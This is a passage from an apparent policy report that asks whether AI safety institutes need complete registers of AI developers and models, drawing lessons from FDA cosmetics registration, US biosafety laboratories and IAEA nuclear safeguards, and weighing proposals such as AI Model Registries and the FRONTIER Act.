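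Companies have disagreed about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia is a member, yet Representative Bill Foster says its staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). IAPS also judged software checks feasible and relatively cheap. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timed signals detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. Cost therefore looks like a weaker objection to the checks than trust.

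### Large runs and small projects

To find a large undeclared training run, a government would do best to start with chip sales and power connections, which are hard to hide at that scale, and then ask each owner or cloud company who was using the chips. Sales and power records would locate the data centre, but officials would need customer records to identify the developer. A developer could defeat the search by smuggling its chips, spreading them over many sites or working in a country whose government wouldn't share its records. Most large runs take place outside Britain, so the British government would depend heavily on what the US government was willing to share.

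Small projects use too few resources to be found this way. With 64 rented chips, a team could reach 10^23 operations, the revoked American order's threshold for biological models, in about 45 days for about $140,000. The French consultancy that trained Heron to break into networks needed 64 chips for only an hour, which cost $128. Many cloud customers have bills like these, and a reporting threshold low enough to include them would overwhelm officials with reports of harmless projects.

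For projects of this size, officials would have to rely on people. A researcher might recognise a worrying method in a paper, or a victim might report an attack. A colleague who knows what a team is building could warn the authorities before the work is finished.

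## What happened when regulators in other fields relied on lists?

Compulsory registration can make an official list much longer. After the United States required cosmetics companies to list their products, the number listed rose about 31-fold. But an accurate list can still omit what matters most. Before 1991, international inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in neighbouring buildings. American officials inspected laboratories that held the most dangerous germs without knowing how many laboratories could handle such germs.

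### Cosmetics and the effect of compulsion

From 1972 to March 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept a voluntary register for cosmetics companies. The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 made registration mandatory. Manufacturers and processors must now register each facility, and the company named on a product's label must list the product and its ingredients with FDA. The requirement took effect on 29 December 2023, but FDA delayed enforcing it until July 2024, according to *Time Flies Cosmetic Manufacturing Facilities are Due for FDA Registration Renewal* (2026).

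| Date | Register | Facilities | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Voluntary | 5,176 | 35,102 |
| January 2025 | Compulsory | 9,528 | 589,762 |
| January 2026 | Compulsory | 14,299 | 992,907 |
| March 2026 | Compulsory | 15,309 | 1,102,092 |

The totals under the voluntary system come from FDA's *Cosmetic Registration Reports*, and the latest totals under the compulsory system come from FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products*. Mondaq's *MoCRA Update FDA Provides Summary Data on Facility Registrations and Product Listings* gives the figures for January 2025, and Foley & Lardner gives those for January 2026.

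The two registers cover slightly different things. The old one covered manufacturers and packers, while the new one covers manufacturers and processors (FDA, *Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program (VCRP)*). Branna (2015) notes that the old register included only products sold to consumers. It had almost 44,000 products on file at the time, so it seems to have shrunk by about a fifth before it closed.

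Exemptions distort the comparison in the other direction. The new law exempts certain small businesses, unless they make riskier products such as those that people inject or that regularly touch the eye. It also exempts some facilities that already follow the rules for drugs or medical devices. Exempt companies can still register, so the new total includes some voluntary entries.

These differences could easily distort the threefold rise in facilities, but they are very unlikely to explain the 31-fold rise in products. Mandatory registration clearly made the list much longer. Its effect on coverage is harder to measure, because FDA has no independent count of the facilities and products that should be listed. If the March 2026 list were complete and the market had not changed since 2023, the voluntary register would have covered 34% of facilities and 3% of products.

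The average number of products per facility rose from about seven to 72. Crowell & Moring's *MoCRA Under the Trump Era* suggests that the largest facilities may have stayed out of the voluntary register. Alternatively, large companies may have joined but listed only some of their products, much as Larkfield could submit Heron for testing but not its engineers' model. In AI, the largest American developers already take part in voluntary testing, so a compulsory register would probably add more of their models, along with smaller and foreign developers.

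The compulsory list also filled slowly. In January 2025, six months after FDA put the duty into effect, it listed 62% of the facilities and 54% of the products that it would list 15 months later. Some of the later entries were presumably new businesses and products, but many were probably overdue. It would be a mistake to judge New York's register of AI developers, or the EU's database of high-risk systems, by its first few months.

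FDA has already put the ingredient lists to good use. Congress had asked it to assess PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in cosmetics. FDA used the listings to identify the 25 most common PFAS and reviewed their safety, as its chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, describes in *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*. Only 0.41% of the products listed in August 2024 contained PFAS, so officials picking products at random would have had to check about 240 on average to find one.

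The underlying model is the closest thing an AI product has to an ingredient. Chinese applications have to name it, but entries in the EU's database will not have to.

Kozlowski also writes that cosmetics companies reported more than three times as many adverse events to FDA once the law required them to report serious ones. The increase suggests that British officials, who rely on AI companies to volunteer their incidents, may be hearing about a minority of them. It doesn't prove that cosmetics became more dangerous or that every cosmetics company now reports.

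Cosmetics are much easier to check than software. A factory stays in one place, and its products are sold in shops with a company's name on the label, so an inspector can buy a lipstick and look it up. Officials could do the same with a chatbot on sale to the public, but not with Larkfield's internal model or a private copy of Heron. A yearly update to the list may be enough for a face cream, but Larkfield could change Heron several times in a year. FDA can also suspend a facility's registration, which makes it illegal to sell its products in the United States, but a sales ban would not deter a foreign developer that gives its model away.

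### Laboratories that nobody had counted

American guidelines divide biological laboratories into four safety levels. The top two, known as high-containment laboratories, handle germs such as anthrax (level 3) and Ebola (level 4). Many federal agencies paid for new ones after somebody mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001. Congress later asked its auditors at GAO which agency was keeping track of these laboratories. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies for *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) and found that none knew how many the country had or was responsible for finding out.

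The government required anyone who possessed a "select agent", a germ or toxin on an official list of severe threats, to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory without any select agents did not have to register, however well equipped it was. Some of these laboratories studied germs that call for level 3 precautions but weren't on the list, such as West Nile virus. Others had built level 3 rooms for work they hoped to do later.

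CDC officials admitted that they didn't know how many level 3 laboratories were outside the programme. They were more confident about level 4, because they thought nobody would pay for such an expensive building except to study select agents. GAO disagreed, pointing out that a laboratory like one in Richmond, Virginia, could test its equipment with harmless substitutes, do all its diagnostic work without live select agents, and never have to register.

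Similarly, governments know nearly all the AI developers that can afford the largest training runs, but far fewer of the rest. A compute threshold also works somewhat like the list of select agents, because a company must register one sign of danger rather than its general ability to do dangerous work. The 2023 US executive order also covered computing clusters, which made it closer to registering laboratories as well as the germs they hold.

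The programme could oversee registered laboratories fairly strictly without a complete list of laboratories. The FBI checked the people who would have access to select agents, and inspectors could arrive without warning. By April 2009, CDC had referred 48 organisations to investigators for possible violations, and 13 of them had received fines totalling almost $2 million.

But the number of laboratories grew much faster than the number of inspectors. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of level 3 laboratories registered with CDC rose from 415 to 1,362, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28, so the number of laboratories per inspector went from about 17 to 49. Many laboratories shared a site, and the number of registered organisations rose less steeply, from 150 to 242. GAO found no evaluation of how the extra work had affected the quality of inspections. An AI safety institute that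 acquired a much longer list without more staff would have the same problem.

GAO examined four incidents in detail:

- an Army scientist's alleged use of his laboratory to prepare the anthrax letters;
- a Texas university's failure to report that people had been exposed to select agents;
- power cuts at CDC's own laboratories;
- the escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a British site.

All four incidents involved laboratories that the authorities already knew about, so a longer list would not have prevented them. But they are not evidence that unlisted laboratories were safe, because GAO chose incidents with plenty of information available, and experts told it that many accidents probably go unreported. The auditors would be least likely to hear about an accident in a laboratory that nobody was monitoring.

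The evidence that unlisted laboratories were dangerous was therefore mostly expert judgement. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily carry a small amount of a select agent to an unregistered laboratory and grow more. After another anthrax attack, these officials would need to know where every high-containment laboratory was to identify the possible sources. The police had a similar difficulty after the attack on Hugging Face.

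Britain already had a more complete system in 2009. A new high-containment laboratory had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and get its consent or a licence before starting work. In practice, the regulator's staff joined discussions while the laboratory was still being designed. GAO recommended that the United States take the smaller step of putting one body in charge of reviewing the number, location and combined risk of its high-containment laboratories.

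Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that the number of laboratories had risen and that still no single agency knew how many the country needed. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety beyond select agents, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. A May 2025 executive order on dangerous pathogen research, as GAO describes it, also concentrates on federally funded work.

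Senator Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a bill in March 2026 that would put one body in charge of reviewing the laboratories and setting national standards. According to congress.wiki (2026), the bill would also make that body study whether to create a public database of them. GAO had found seventeen years earlier that nobody had a full list. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

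Germs are closer to software than most things governments track, because they multiply. GAO warned that existing technology made it difficult to control inventories of biological agents. A count of the vials in a freezer can be right even if somebody has taken a few cells from one of them. But growing germs takes skill, equipment and time, while anyone with a hard drive can copy Heron. Officials also know what anthrax does before they list it, whereas they have to test each new AI model to find out what it can do, and further training can make the results out of date.

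### Iraq's declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections but hid a large nuclear programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that Iraq's agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anything else.

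After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors gained access to the rest of the country. David Kay, who led one of the inspection teams, estimated that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved in the nuclear program, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

The discovery made inspectors pay much more attention to the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that checking correctness means confirming that declared nuclear material has not gone into weapons, while checking completeness means confirming that there is no undeclared material or activity.

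In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material again. According to FAS, it listed only what it had declared before and left out much larger amounts that it had bought or made in secret. Inspectors could have verified everything on the list without learning anything about the rest.

The inspectors found out more by looking elsewhere. Other governments had aerial or satellite images that pointed to an army barracks. Iraqi guards refused to let the inspectors in, and some fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance with equipment for enriching uranium. In July Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in a new declaration.

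The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose Larkfield declares the three models it sells, and testers confirm the training compute it reports for each. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if it should also have included Larkfield's fourth model, which only its engineers use. Testing the three declared models more thoroughly would not reveal the fourth.

### What inspectors can now conclude

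Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's member states confirmed that inspectors had a duty to check completeness as well as correctness. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the protocol gave inspectors new powers to enter every building on a declared site, ask to visit other places if they have a question or find an inconsistency, and take environmental samples outside declared facilities. It also requires countries to report their plans for nuclear fuel and their manufacture and export of specialised equipment.

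The negotiators left some gaps to limit the cost to industry. The IAEA had proposed that countries report both imports and exports of equipment, but the protocol requires routine reports only of exports, without systematic checks. It also leaves out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

The IAEA now answers the two questions separately. The next table uses its published figures for 2024, which cover the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements to declare their nuclear material.

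| Country's position | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| Outdated rules for countries with little nuclear material | 15 | No conclusion |

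Inspectors were therefore willing to vouch that declarations were complete in 41% of these countries. In another 51%, they would vouch only for what the country had declared. The number of countries in the first group was still 75 for 2025, with 63 evaluations continuing, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). These results came nearly three decades after the protocol, even though the material is hard to make and fairly easy to detect.

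It also takes a lot of work. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 2025. That year it collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

Even a list that inspectors have verified goes out of date when they lose access. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) said that inspectors had been unable to visit the Iranian facilities hit by military attacks for almost a year, and had lost track of the material there. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) states that this material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It was already on the inspectors' list, because Iran had declared it. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned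 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November Iran was still refusing to let inspectors see an enrichment plant or its design. The British institute had a similar but milder problem when it lost early access to American models in September.

### How much of the nuclear system could work for AI

An AI safety institute could adopt the two separate conclusions now, without any new law. For each developer, it could state whether the information about declared models was accurate and whether it had looked for undeclared ones. If it had no way to look, it could say so, as the IAEA does for countries without the Additional Protocol. Otherwise, a minister who reads that a company "passed" its tests may assume that the testers saw everything the company had.

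The right to look around a declared site would be more valuable, but it would need a law or a much stronger agreement than the institutes have now. At Larkfield, officials could ask to see records of every large training run and interview the engineers about the models they use. This would help them find hidden models at known developers, where many of the most capable ones may be, but it would be less help in finding a developer that nobody had heard of.

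Physical evidence is the hardest part of the system to reproduce for AI. If a kilogram of uranium leaves a store, inspectors can look for a shortfall. If someone steals a copy of Heron's weights, Larkfield still has the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors also cannot seal a model in a container or wipe a surface for traces of it. A large training run does leave records of chips and electricity, but a copy of the finished model can fit on a few drives.

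Software also changes too quickly for the IAEA's practice of publishing its conclusions once a year. A statement that Larkfield's declaration was complete could be wrong by the following week.

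## Which parts of an institute's work need a complete list?

An institute needs a complete list for only a few of its tasks. It can examine the leading models if it knows of a dozen or so developers, and it can improve its tests without any list. A partial list is much less useful for tracing an attack to its source, and no institute could use one to rule out a secret project.

### The argument for registration first

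The case for starting with a list is that a government can't test, regulate or warn people about a model it doesn't know exists. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) write in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that "the wise and legitimate governance of AI begins with registration." At the time, governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, and companies had to guess what their rivals were building. Knowing who was responsible for each model would also help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and limits on biological weapons.

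They also argued on democratic grounds that executives who answer to shareholders, however careful, shouldn't be the only ones to decide how fast to release a powerful technology and which tests it should pass first.

Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to expose troublemakers too, because honest companies would sign up and officials could concentrate on the rest. But officials would first have to find out who the rest were. To address this, they proposed making it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask for proof of registration. A hospital or bank might well notice a supplier without proof, but this check would miss a developer that had no customers.

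*Frontier AI Regulation*, from the same year, warns that regulators who don't understand the industry may pick the wrong companies to regulate or the wrong remedies. It recommends audits as well as registration. *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield wrote with Elliot McKernon and two others in 2024, adds that a company that registers has to name somebody who can accept the legal papers that begin a case against it.

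The three proposals agree partly because Hadfield worked on all of them, though *Frontier AI Regulation* has 23 other authors. Cuéllar and O'Reilly also worked on *AI Model Registries*.

### What developers would have to register

*AI Model Registries* is the most detailed of the three. Developers would have to register a model before opening it to the public if it met any of these conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
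- it trained on at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time;
- it took at least 10^23 operations, and either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in such a field easier.

The high-risk fields include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. The next table shows what developers would report and what they could keep private.

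| Subject | What the developer reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, emergency contacts | Owners and revenue, at least at first |
| Training | Compute to within 10%; amount of data to within 5%; types of data | Where the data came from and who owns the copyright |
| Design | Number of parameters, general architecture | Details that would let a rival copy the model |
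| Hardware | Total computing capacity, name of any cloud provider | Locations of data centres |
| Safety | Results of its own tests; how it protects the model and monitors its use | Any test it hasn't already chosen to run |

Larkfield's Heron model is below the first three thresholds, so Larkfield would have to register it only if it met the fourth condition, for example if testers showed that it made cyberattacks easier for beginners.

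The French consultancy that trained Heron to break into networks would not have to register even if it met the fourth condition, because it never offers its version to the public. Larkfield's private model would be exempt for the same reason. The proposal exempts unreleased models because developers abandon many of them, and because early entries would contain guesses about compute and capabilities. It acknowledges that a model could cause harm before release. The exemption has become much harder to defend since an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into Hugging Face.

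Developers would check their entries twice a year but wouldn't have to fill in the whole form for every update. If Larkfield registered a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then released a version that took 1.4 × 10^26, it could just add the new version's name. A version that took 1.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry, because that exceeds the original by more than 20%. This would save a lot of paperwork, but a small amount of extra training can add a dangerous skill, and officials would learn of the skill only if the developer tested for it.

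### How the proposals have changed since 2024

More recent proposals would require developers to report information earlier. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) would have developers register frontier systems whether or not they plan to release them, and document where their computing clusters are, which *AI Model Registries* left out for security reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make companies notify the government before a frontier training run. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually approve some runs in advance. The extra burden should be small at first, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

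The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create what *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the first federal registry of frontier developers. A company would have to register if it had trained or started training a model above the compute threshold and, in the previous three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million.

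That would cover some companies that New York's revenue test exempts, but it could still miss a start-up with almost no revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion whose website had about 320 words. Its sales could determine whether it would have to register.

The form is much like New York's and doesn't ask for a list of models. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds, but the bill gives it no power to lower them, so as developers learn to train capable models with less compute, the register could miss more of them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill waiting in committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. President Trump may not welcome it. The Hoover Institution notes that he withdrew a more ambitious draft of June's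 executive order because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) now calls for registration of autonomous agents as well as frontier models. Hadfield explains in *AI safety and governance* that courts need to know who is responsible for an agent before they can enforce its contracts or hold anyone liable for its mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-level scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its purpose, the company responsible for it, the data it can use and how independently it can act. In return, that company gets some legal protection, which may persuade more companies to register than a small fine would.

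Agents are harder to list than companies. *How to Count AIs* points out that they can copy themselves, split and merge, and that one agent may already consist of several running copies of different models. After a workshop in August 2026 that Hadfield co-hosted, AI Frontiers published proposals that include identifiers for agents and "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. The cards could help an institute decide what to test next, even if nobody had counted the agents.

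### What each task needs

The next table separates the tasks that people often combine under "oversight".

| Task | List needed | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the leading models | The largest developers | Early access |
| Developing test methods | None | A variety of models to practise on |
| Tracking trends | The largest developers | Dates and results for unreleased models |
| Warning the government | None for a general warning | Good evidence; for a specific flaw, the names of users |
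| Tracing an incident to a developer | Every developer that could have caused it | Technical evidence and developers' records |
| Applying a rule equally | Everyone the rule covers | Power to enforce it |
| Ruling out a dangerous project | Everyone, including small teams | A way to check that the list is complete |

A short list is enough for examining the leading models because so few companies make them. Adding 500 small developers to the list wouldn't help an institute test OpenAI's next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. An institute that took this approach could get to know each company well, including its security and internal models, instead of starting from scratch with each model.

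Developing test methods requires even less. Researchers can practise on open-weight models without asking anyone. They need a variety of models, because a test that works on a chatbot may fail on a model that designs proteins, but a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

An institute can also track trends at the frontier by following only the largest developers, provided that they disclose their unreleased work. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better on many tests, in December 2021. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that Gopher seems to have existed since December 2020. Anyone who relied on announcements would have thought that DeepMind took 19 months to catch up, when it took about seven. DeepMind was already famous, so a longer list of companies would not have corrected the mistake.

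AISI didn't need an inventory to send the Prime Minister its warning in November. If it found a dangerous flaw in Heron, though, it would want to tell every hospital and insurer that used the model. To find them, AISI would need Larkfield's customer records or a register that named the model behind each product, since a list of developers wouldn't help much.

Tracing an incident is where a more complete list starts to matter. Suppose an unknown agent attacks a hospital, and investigators think there is a 90% chance that its developer is one of 12 on their list. They ask all 12, and all deny it. If a guilty developer would deny it 20% of the time, whether or not it knew the truth, the chance that the culprit is not on the list rises from 10% to:

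0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

If there had instead been a 99% chance that the list included the culprit, the same denials would leave only about a 5% chance that the culprit was not on it. The investigators would then have good reason to inspect the 12 companies' records rather than search beyond the list.

However, a list can't make a developer report an incident. Herbosch explains that "property" in the EU's definition of a serious incident seems to mean physical objects, and the attack on Hugging Face damaged none. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines on cybersecurity breaches. As with the Medicare breach, a clear duty to report would probably help more than a longer list.

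Regulators are usually responsible for applying a rule equally, but they may rely on an institute to find out who is covered. Suppose a rule applies to ten developers and compliance costs each of them $2 million a year. If officials know of only eight, the other two each save $2 million a year by staying quiet. The regulator needs a complete list of the developers its rule covers, which is far easier to make than a complete list of who is building what. The list would be short for a rule covering companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, but very long for one covering every model that could help with a cyberattack.

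To rule out a dangerous project, an institute would need to know about even the small teams, including any that could do the work with 64 rented chips. It would also need independent evidence that no team was missing from its list, just as nuclear inspectors need such evidence before they conclude that a country has no undeclared material. The proposed registers all fall far short of this standard.

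### Objections to registers

A register could burden small firms. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could favour a few rich companies over developers with fewer resources, and that many of its concerns about licensing also apply to registration. Suspicion is reasonable here because *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed registration, had several authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft at the time.

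High thresholds and short forms mostly answer this objection, because a company with the money for a training run of 10^26 operations can spare an afternoon for paperwork. The objection is stronger against the fourth condition in *AI Model Registries*. A university team could afford to train a biology model with 10^23 operations but may not have a lawyer to tell it whether the condition applies. For such teams, a form with only a name, a contact and a sentence about the model would be fairer than the full set of questions.

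Developers also worry about protecting their secrets, and a government database of their methods would attract spies. *AI Model Registries* notes that governments have lost sensitive data, including 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. It proposes keeping entries confidential and leaving out the most dangerous details. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that officials should delete data they no longer need and let only a few people see the rest. These precautions are sensible, but they may not work. Officials can't leak information they never collected, such as a data centre's address, which is a good argument against the longer list of questions in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

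Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a model is missing from the registry. As a compromise, *AI Model Registries* suggests a website where anyone can check whether a developer has registered a particular model. A researcher who already suspected a model was missing could then find out without seeing how it was trained.

A list can also make people feel safer than they should. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's first government-wide register, argues that registers shape how officials are held accountable. The government published the register in November 2025, with more than 400 systems from over 40 institutions. A citizen who looked through it might assume that anything missing was unimportant, but in the United States, Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system off its own inventory.

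*AI Model Registries* proposes letting developers display a logo to show that a model is registered, which would make this problem worse. The paper recognizes that the public may mistake weak safety tests for proof of safety, and a register that requires no tests carries the same danger. I would drop the logo and keep the website. If officials want a logo anyway, it should carry a plain statement that nobody in government has tested the model.

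Staff time is a more serious constraint, because an expert who spends a month checking addresses can't spend that month on a dangerous model. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and recommend that they oversee developers closely while urgently building their own capacity.

Keeping a short register needn't take much of that expert's time. If 30 developers each filed twice a year and an official spent four hours on each form, the work would take 240 hours, or about six weeks for one person. That person could be a clerk in another department, and the FRONTIER Act would charge developers fees to cover the cost. Finding the developers that hadn't filed would take much longer and need more skill, so the search would compete for the institute's staff more than the register would.

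Finally, a list may change little if the institute has no right to see the models on it. AISI knew which companies made the models it lost access to in September. Supporters reply that registration can come with other powers. Hadfield and colleagues would let officials remove a developer from the register for deceiving them, which would make its models illegal to use. The threat is powerful but might be too drastic to carry out against a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals.

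The *FRONTIER Act* would require developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years to hire a licensed independent verifier and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The verifier would also assess the risks from models the developers use internally, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. This would give officials much more information than the register, but only about companies they could already identify.

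### Whether unknown developers could cause serious harm

Both sides can accept that a few developers make most of the leading models. They disagree most about whether a developer outside that group could cause serious harm. If one could, even excellent tests of OpenAI's and Google's models would leave a dangerous gap in oversight. Otherwise, an institute would do best to study the known companies closely, and a longer list would distract it from that work.

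Supporters of registers don't always consider what this implies for the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations would mostly produce a list of famous companies, as in New York. A lower one would reveal more unknown developers, but also cover more of the small firms that high thresholds are meant to protect. The fourth condition in *AI Model Registries* is meant to avoid this problem by covering dangerous subjects as well as large models. I think it is the most valuable part of the proposal and the hardest to enforce.

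Some evidence suggests that outsiders can catch up quickly. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that other developers commonly match or improve on a new result within one or two years. About three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate it, although later work suggests that their method doesn't match its abilities. Researchers also asked a specialised drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules, and it suggested more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Somebody would still have had to make them. *Frontier AI Regulation* excludes such specialised systems from its definition of frontier AI.

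Opponents can use the same delay to argue for testing the leaders. If it takes outsiders a year to catch up, an institute that tests the best models today learns what outsiders may be able to do next year. Governments could use that year to repair software or tighten controls on dangerous materials. Testing the leaders works well for abilities that appear first in the leading models, but it would miss a small biology model that can do something no chatbot can.

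An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose an institute has ten testers, whose work removes 50% of the risk from known developers. If it moved two of them to searching for unknown developers, the remaining eight would remove 45% of the known risk, and the search would let the government remove 20% of the unknown risk. If known developers account for a share p of all risk, the institute should move the two testers when:

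0.20 × (1 − p) > 0.05 × p

An institute should start searching for unknown developers if it thinks known developers account for less than 80% of the risk. If it thinks they account for 90%, it should keep all ten people on their current work.

Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from unknown developers, and the incidents of 2026 are a poor guide because incidents involving those developers may go unrecorded. The best-documented break-ins involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but if an unknown developer's agent had caused the Medicare breach, Australia might never have found out.
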